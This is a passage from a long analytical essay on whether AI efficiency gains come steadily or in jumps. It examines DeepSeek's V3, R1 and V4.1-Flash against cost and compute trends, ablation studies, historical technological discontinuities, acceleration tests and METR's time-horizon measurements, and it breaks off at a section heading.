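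Amodei's calculation uses a full year between the training of Sonnet and V3, but the dates in his essay give a shorter gap. Writing in late January 2025, he says Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier and V3 in November and December 2024, which makes the gap 7 to 10 months. Over 8.5 months, the midpoint, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 if they fall fourfold a year, or 3.6 if they fall sixfold.

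The next table repeats the comparison for three readings of "a few" tens of millions. The second column is Sonnet's cost divided by V3's $5.576 million. The third is half of that, because Amodei judges that a model of V3's quality should cost half as much as Sonnet even without any progress.

| Sonnet's cost | Sonnet ÷ V3 | Saving at equal quality | Residual at 4-fold a year | Residual at 6-fold a year |
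|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $30 million | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| $50 million | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A residual of 1 means a model is exactly on trend, and a lower one means it is behind. Amodei's conclusion holds for the first two rows, but if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend.

The allowance for quality is the least certain number in the calculation. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet 90.2 to 78.3 on a mathematics benchmark, but lost 42.0 to 50.8 in software engineering and 59.1 to 65.0 on PhD-level science questions. DeepSeek used the October 2024 update of Sonnet, which presumably benefited from some later work. If the two models were equally good, every residual in the table would double. With Sonnet at $30 million, V3 would then be 1.5 to 2 times better than the trend.

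The comparison is in dollars, but the sixfold rate covers only FLOP. Cheaper chips and faster arithmetic should have added to the expected saving, which would make the residuals in the last column lower still. The rent is also an assumption. At $3 an hour, V3 would have cost $8.4 million and every residual would fall by a third.

### Choosing the older model

V3 thus has a residual of 4.7 against one reference and about 1 against the other. Llama was a weak reference because Meta trained it as a dense model with 16-bit numbers, four years after Google had published a mixture-of-experts design. Part of V3's advantage over Llama comes from methods that were already available, but the calculation counts them as progress made in those five months.

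The measured residual is the new model's true lead over the trend multiplied by the older model's lag behind it. V3 could have been exactly on trend if Llama had used 4.7 times as much compute as the best methods of July 2024 required. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Llama lagged by that much.

A comparison with another open-weight model gives a result in between. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024, three months before V3, and trained it on 18 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, so by the usual rule its training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion), or 2.4 times V3's compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress should cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, which leaves a residual of 1.5. V3 did better than Qwen on most benchmarks, so 1.5 is a minimum. If Qwen would have needed twice the compute to match V3, the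 residual would be 3.

The forum post of December 2025 proposed a much faster rate, 60-fold a year, at which later developers catch up with compute-heavy models. At that rate, V3's residual against Llama would be only 1.8. But the rate was derived partly from comparisons with Llama 3.1 405B, so the argument is partly circular.

The best way to tell whether the whole field has sped up is to compare a new model with the most efficient older model of similar ability. But the most efficient models often belong to companies that keep their compute secret. Outsiders can estimate Llama's and Qwen's compute fairly well, but for Sonnet they have to rely on what Amodei has said.

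Amodei has an interest in the answer because he runs a competitor and wrote the essay mainly to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold DeepSeek back. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* covered the essay as an argument for those controls. Patel and colleagues also put Sonnet's cost in the tens of millions of dollars, but they wrote two days after Amodei and cite him on other points, so they may be repeating his figure.

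Epoch AI, which does not have that interest, provides some support. It compared V3 with models from the leading American developers and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is a factor of 2.4. Epoch AI called this a best guess, and it could not see the American companies' training data either. Still, two estimates made in quite different ways put V3 level with or behind the best closed models. DeepSeek was most likely well ahead of Meta and moderately ahead of the best other open-weight developers, but close to the trend among the companies that led the field.

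### Was DeepSeek a surprise anyway?

A result can be on trend and still surprise people for other reasons. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, by Patel and colleagues' count, and it used H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. In October 2023 the American government banned sales of the H800 to China as well. Amodei disputes that scarcity drove DeepSeek's inventions, arguing that its chip fleet was not drastically smaller than those of its American competitors. But the fleet estimate includes many chips that DeepSeek did not use for V3, and its engineers had to work around the H800's slow links.

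R1 was also very close to the frontier. It scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7. Overall, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' results. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place in the Arena ranking that corrects for length and formatting. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 under a permissive licence, and by September 2025 users had downloaded it 10.9 million times.

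Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1. A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* replied that R1-Zero was the real novelty, and quoted the team behind the ARC Prize, a contest for general reasoning, who considered it "significantly more important than R1". DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, without first showing it worked solutions. If such solutions are unnecessary, developers can improve reasoning without paying people to write them. That finding about training methods would be important, but it would not change the estimate of V3's training efficiency.

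Informed observers arguably should have expected R1, because V3, the model it was built on, had been public for almost a month. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5 per cent to the GPU-hours. Amodei's explanation was that reasoning training was new, companies had so far spent little on it, and an increase from $0.1 million to $1 million could still bring very large gains. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues found it cheaper than R1 and better on the three benchmarks that Google had reported.

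R1 looked more extraordinary on price than on training cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. OpenAI had announced o1 some four months earlier. If the price of a given performance falls 13-fold a year, it should fall about 2.4-fold in four months, which leaves a factor of more than 11 that the trend doesn't explain. But Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large margin and DeepSeek's very small one, so most of the 27-fold gap was not a gain in efficiency.

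## Do efficiency gains come smoothly or in jumps?

Efficiency gains in AI usually come from several methods at once, most of them already known. DeepSeek-V3 achieved its low cost this way. Researchers have found very few single innovations that cut training compute by more than half, but one of them, the Transformer, may account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023.

### What single changes are worth

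Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations on a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
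|---|---|
| Rescaling the data before each main step of a layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The measured gains were also well below those reported in the papers that first proposed the methods, which is a reason to discount a developer's own figure for a new technique.

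The gains from separate improvements don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the measured difference was 1.33-fold, while multiplying the separate results predicted about 3.5-fold. For the step from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the newer engine's contribution. A developer who multiplies the separate gains from five improvements can likewise overstate the total.

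Some methods were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the shortfall, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

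L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A is a constant for each design, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

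The other gain that grew with compute came from a correction to how developers divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and other researchers recommended that developers with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that gives an efficiency gain from this correction of only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

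They then extended both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they used for 2023. The gains multiply, so the table below uses logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of the budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

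Two changes make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to better data, errors in their extrapolation or many small innovations that they didn't test.

### How one invention can look like a steady trend

Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as the old one when it appears, and its advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did. Suppose also that developers increase their training compute fourfold a year and invent nothing else.

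| Year | Training compute | Gain over the old design | Gain if compute had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 29 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 50 | 10 |

Comparing each year's model with the old design would show algorithmic progress of about 70 per cent a year, although all of it comes from one invention in year 0. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress of 63 per cent a year when they compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with LSTMs. When they compared the same series with ordinary Transformers, its advantage stayed constant at twofold, so they found no yearly progress.

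The smooth trend in training compute may therefore depend on growing budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much, using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as budgets grew from 2017 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

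But progress might not slow that much if budgets stopped growing, because researchers look for methods that suit the compute they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that rising budgets led researchers to methods that work best at large scale. If compute stayed scarce for long, they might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

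### How firm is the reconstruction?

The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's newsletter essay calls heroic. If the difference between the two values of α were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla changes remained the largest part of the progress in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the finding that progress was concentrated in those two changes is better supported than the size of the total gain. Even so, they may have underrated the LSTM, since researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and never put the same effort into LSTMs.

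Mixture of experts may also be more valuable at scale than they assumed. Forethought cites two studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain over a dense model at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with compute, but their estimates are too far apart to establish how large it is.

Data is the main rival explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the period, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold (an average of 1.51-fold a year), and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year), but progress was uneven. One newer collection, the Pile, did much worse than its predecessor, probably because its patents, court opinions and scientific papers were little help on a test of general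 multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han warn that carefully chosen text may help small models more than large ones.

### Gains that shrink

Some innovations help less as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting parameters, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had typically claimed that such alternatives trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Part of that claimed advantage came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing a single setting in one widely copied recipe made AdamW itself twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

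Changes to the Transformer's design have done no better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 modified versions and an unmodified one on the same text with the same settings. At 1.2 billion parameters, six versions beat the unmodified one on a set of 12 benchmarks by more than chance would explain, six did worse, and seven showed no clear difference. Only two of the improvements passed a stricter statistical test that allows for having tried 19 versions. One of those two broke down during training at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other raised the average benchmark score by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each version, which might have improved some of them. But an earlier study of more than 40 modifications, on a model about a fifth of the size, reached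 the same conclusion.

Amodei, writing from inside a leading company, reports larger gains but the same pattern. He wrote that every frontier developer regularly finds ways to save compute, often by about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and "every once in a while" about 10-fold. Twelve separate 1.2-fold gains would multiply to nearly 9-fold if they combined perfectly, so a steady supply of small improvements can produce rapid progress without any jump.

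Several smaller gains can also multiply into a startling headline figure. Nanochat, a small language model, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning methods (5-fold) and better use of the chips (2.5-fold). The saving took seven years, and no single part comes close to the total. The breakdown into four parts is a guess by an author who admits to having no experience training language models.

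### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, is the best-known attempt to count how often one invention breaks a trend in technology generally. The investigators collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress (AI Impacts, 2019) by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They completed 21 case studies, covering 38 trends.

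They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, after rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the old trend was clear enough to make the break from it convincing.

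They found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those came from just ten events. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Some jumps coincided with a lasting change of pace. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterward.

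In the trends that AI Impacts studied, an average of 1.4 per cent of new data points were large and robust jumps. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A rougher survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 8 per cent of technologies, compared with 32 per cent of the trends that AI Impacts studied.

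Whether progress jumps also depends on how it is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per unit of weight but not clearly in energy per dollar. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress. Of six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton one worker could gin in a day, only two contained such a jump, and neither jump was large. The training compute needed for a given ability seems closer to the second kind of measure.

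Two of the cases came from AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the boom in deep learning. The investigators had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with, however. The other was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

However, these thresholds are almost impossibly high for AI efficiency. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, ten years of progress would cut it 59,000-fold. Even the Transformer's 352-fold gain would equal only a little over five years of progress. The AI Impacts figures are therefore evidence that extreme jumps are rare, but they are little help in estimating how often a developer beats the trend by a factor of three or five.

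### Does AI move by punctuated equilibria?

Some writers think AI changes in jumps rather than smoothly. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) apply to AI a theory from evolutionary biology, which holds that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. They divide AI's history since 1943 into five eras, the latest beginning with the Transformer in 2017. Within that era they mark further breaks at GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's o1. They also call DeepSeek's January 2025 release a punctuation event, because it wiped out $589 billion of market value and, in their view, overturned assumptions about cost overnight.

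They propose a way to detect such events from the shares of use that different AI systems have in different settings. If each share is p, the spread of use is

H = −Σ p ln p

H is zero when one system has all the use and grows as use spreads more evenly. A punctuation occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate. Baciak and colleagues state that ChatGPT and DeepSeek far exceeded that rate, but they calculate neither H nor the rate, and leave the calibration to future work. H could also miss an upheaval. If the leader's market share falls from 80 per cent to 20 and a new model takes the other 80, H is 0.50 before and after.

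Their main quantitative evidence is Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the top model score on its combined index of benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was nine months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek cannot have caused the acceleration. The acceleration also does not fit the theory well, because punctuated equilibrium predicts a long period of little change and then a leap, while the index rose steadily before April 2024 and faster afterward.

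DeepSeek's V3 was close to the trend among the leading developers and still used the Transformer design, so its efficiency does not look like a jump either. Its release caused sudden changes mainly in share prices and in beliefs about which companies could compete.

A milder version of the theory has better support. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of small refinements and a few rare changes of architecture. They also found that the Transformer's advantage was modest at small amounts of compute and became enormous only as developers used more, so a change of architecture might not look like a jump when it happens.

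### A starting estimate

What share of announced efficiency gains are large, general and lasting? For a practical estimate, a gain can count as large if the new method is at least three times as efficient as the best existing one, general if it holds across many tasks and at the scale of frontier models, and lasting if developers still rely on it two years later.

None of the 19 design changes that Zhao and colleagues tested would pass, and neither would any of the ten alternatives to AdamW. If these 29 methods were a random sample, the true pass rate would be unlikely to exceed about 10 per cent, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no passes less than 5 per cent of the time. But most of them are research proposals for a single component, while the news that moves markets usually concerns a complete model that combines many methods.

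The historical record gives another estimate. In the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues covered, the Transformer and Chinchilla changes count as successes, and mixture of experts may too. If about five efficiency announcements a year attract wide attention, two or three successes among 55 announcements is 4 to 5 per cent. The figure of five a year is invented but plausible. Large gains can also appear outside training compute, and reasoning models might add another success.

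About 5 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point, with a plausible range from 1 to 15 per cent. Counting twenty announcements a year instead of five, with the same two or three successes, would lower the share to only about 1 per cent. The estimate applies before anyone has looked at the details of a claim. It should be higher for a gain measured at full scale against an efficient recent model, and lower for one measured on a small model against a poorly tuned rival.

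## How can one tell a step from an inflection point?

A level shift and a slope change can look exactly alike on the day of a release, but they imply different results for later models.

Suppose the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, or about 0.14 units every three months. A developer then releases a model 0.14 units above the trend. The table shows how far the best available model would be above the old trend under three explanations.

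| Months after release | Early arrival | Level shift | Pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

An observer should keep extending the old trend on a graph and watch the gap between it and new results. The gap soon closes if the breakthrough was an early arrival, stays the same if it was a level shift, and grows if the pace has doubled.

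Real scores scatter around any trend, which makes the wait longer. Suppose a frontier model arrives every three months and its score typically misses the true line by σ = 0.1 units. The uncertainty (standard error) of a slope fitted to the new releases is

σ ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is each release date in years and t̄ is their average. With three releases over six months, the uncertainty is 0.28 units a year. The difference between the old pace and a doubled one is 0.55, only about twice as large, so the evidence is suggestive at best. With five releases over a year, the uncertainty falls to 0.13 and the same difference is more than four times as large. About a year of data would settle the matter in this example, and real cases are harder because nobody knows in advance when the new trend began.

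### A test for acceleration

Ho and colleagues built a test that also estimates the date of the change. They fit two straight lines to the capability scores of frontier models, one before a breakpoint and one after it, and place the breakpoint where the lines fit the scores best. If the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set threshold, the change counts as an acceleration.

Researchers first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one example, they simulated 600 models over ten years, with the pace of progress doubling at the start of 2027. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and estimated its capability from those scores alone. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times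 as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The test also produced many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it found an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period covered. This is probably partly because the breakpoint isn't fixed in advance, so it can fall on whichever date makes random scatter look most like a bend.

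Suppose that ten periods in every hundred contain a real acceleration and that the test catches nine of them. At that false-alarm rate, the test would also flag 34 of the other 90 periods, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag cases for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

On real data, the slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, making it 1.95 times as steep. That is just under the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues set, so by their rule the test did not detect an acceleration. Their main text dates the break to April 2024, while a figure caption dates it to March.

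Either date is about half a year before the first reasoning models, possibly because of the shape of the fit. In the simulated data, the two lines meet at the breakpoint, and a fit with that shape can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump near the end of the data, the best fit may be a steeper line that starts somewhat before the jump. A break in the spring could therefore reflect either a jump in the autumn or an earlier change, such as better training data.

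### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take skilled people about two hours, however long the model works on them.

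In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the horizon of the best models. The last column follows from them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
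| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The horizon has doubled faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, which suggests an acceleration. Epoch AI estimates a 40 per cent acceleration on METR's measure in October 2024 and a larger one on its own index in April 2024.

The estimated pace also depends on which tasks are used. Changing the tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend even though the models had not changed. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

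Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

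This could account for some of the apparent acceleration, because models crossed the easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of 60 minutes, a doubling roughly every 80 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling about every 113 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The pace seems to have slowed once models left the easy stretch, but it remained well above the long-run average. This check is rough because it uses only three models and the margins of error are wide.

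The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, carried that uncertainty through METR's calculations. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would change the slope.

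The newest models have time horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so an observer can't use these figures to tell whether the doubling time has changed again since then. The full title of METR's November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

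A further acceleration may already have happened. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before on a benchmark index called AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI itself had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. The estimate covers one company, so it isn't enough to show that the whole field has sped up.

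### Reasoning models, a change that lasted

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, were the first reasoning models. They are the best recent example of a slope change that outsiders could have suspected early but could have confirmed only much later.

When OpenAI released o1, the model's scores alone were compatible with a one-time step. OpenAI's charts were a stronger clue to an inflection point. They showed accuracy on a mathematics competition continuing to rise with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer, which suggested that developers had a new way to keep improving models. Another clue was how quickly rivals followed, because a method they can copy in months can change the pace of the whole field. Google released a reasoning model in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that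 o1 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for a little over three months, whereas GPT-4 had led it for about a year.

Seven months after the first reasoning models, scores on the index, which uses the approach of Ho and colleagues on a different scale, still did not rule out the old pace of progress. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6, the full version of o1 (December 2024) at 142.7 and o3 (April 2025) at 147.1. The rise from o1-mini to o1 could have been a one-time jump, so the rise from o1 to o3 is a better test of whether the pace changed. Over that period, the best score rose at about 13 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 8 before April 2024. But each score has a margin of error, and if those errors are independent, the pace from o1 to o3 could have been anything from 7 to 20 points a year.

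Later models kept up the faster pace. Since September 2024, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. This comparison is stronger evidence than the date of the break that the acceleration came from reasoning. But it probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because developers moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models.

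Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They published that check and their acceleration test in December 2025, 15 months after o1-preview was released. METR's original paper had noted a possible speed-up in March 2025, and its January 2026 update added evidence for it.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the indexes suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures (three of four, according to Tech Jack Solutions). But those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

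A steeper slope can also end. Amodei attributed the early gains from reasoning training partly to its tiny budgets. Two more tenfold increases from $1 million would bring spending to $100 million, about what a whole model might cost, and any further increase would require a larger total budget. A slope change therefore needs rechecking every year or so, even after the data have confirmed it.

### Questions for the day of the announcement

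Investors and forecasters usually can't wait a year. Until later data arrive, they can ask six questions about an announced saving.

| Question | What a "no" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Does the saving hold at equal quality on independent tests? | Some of the saving comes from a worse model |
| Does it hold at frontier scale? | It may shrink in larger models, as the gains from alternatives to AdamW did |
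| Does it cover the whole cost? | The total falls by much less than the headline figure |
| Have others reproduced it? | It may depend on unpublished data or settings |
| Does it add to known methods? | Developers who already use those methods gain little |
| Does it open a direction that developers can scale further? | It is probably a level shift at most |

The questions do not deserve equal weight. The first five mostly help to judge how large a gain is, and the last helps to judge whether it could change the pace of progress. OpenAI's o1 did badly on cost, since it wrote long answers at a high price per token, but it still marked a slope change because developers could scale the method. A method could pass every other test and still be a one-time gain if nobody can develop it further.

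### What DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026, with open weights. According to DeepSeek's announcement (2026), the model's KV cache needs a quarter of the chip memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's needed. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), explains how.

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, and which read far more text than they write. The model has 40 layers, but almost all input tokens go through only the first 20, because the model computes the long-range cache for the upper layers directly from the output of layer 20. It therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which nearly halves the arithmetic needed for reading.

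This split does not save memory by itself. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) analysed a simplified version of the design and found that its cache was as large as an ordinary model's. The memory saving comes from sharing the cache between layers and storing it in 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers.

The published design is detailed enough to check the headline figure of 890 bytes per token. Only four layers create a long-range cache, and the others reuse it or look only at nearby text. Three of the four are in the lower half and store one entry for every two tokens. The fourth is in the upper half and stores one entry per token. That makes 2.5 entries per token (3 × ½ + 1). An entry has 512 numbers at half a byte each, 32 bytes of scaling factors, and a 68-byte key that the model uses to find it:

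2.5 × (256 + 32 + 68) = 890 bytes

A text of a million tokens thus needs 0.89 gigabytes of long-range cache, compared with about 3.6 gigabytes in V4-Flash.

The saving on disk is larger because DeepSeek stopped storing part of the cache there. Each layer also keeps a short-range cache of the latest 128 tokens, and in V4 the saved copies of these caches took up nearly half the disk space. V4.1-Flash keeps the copies in ordinary memory for a few minutes and, if they have expired, rebuilds them approximately by reprocessing the last 128 tokens. Removing them from disk roughly halves the space used, and storing a quarter as much long-range data reduces it to about an eighth.

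### Is the quality the same?

DeepSeek's own tests show no general loss of quality. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash beat V4-Flash on 11 of 16 text benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on four. The score rose from 69.5 to 79.4 on a coding test but fell from 85.7 to 80.2 on a multilingual mathematics test. On the benchmark for long texts, where a compressed cache seems most likely to do harm, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro.

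These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the smaller cache, because V4.1-Flash also has better training data and 552 billion parameters in its main network, almost twice as many as V4-Flash. These changes could hide a loss from compression. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the new cache. DeepSeek describes the losses from individual changes as marginal or negligible, but warns that in untested situations the model may select the wrong parts of a long text or rebuild its short-range cache badly.

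There is less independent evidence. DeepSeek's announcement cites "tests by multiple parties" that put the model ahead of V4-Pro, but does not name the parties. Helix, a company that planned to run the model, described the figures as DeepSeek's claims and had not yet measured them. Outsiders can test the figures because the weights are public and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide explains how to run the model with widely used open-source software. Memory use is fairly easy to check, but quality on long and unusual tasks will take more work.

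### Does it hold at frontier scale, and for the whole cost?

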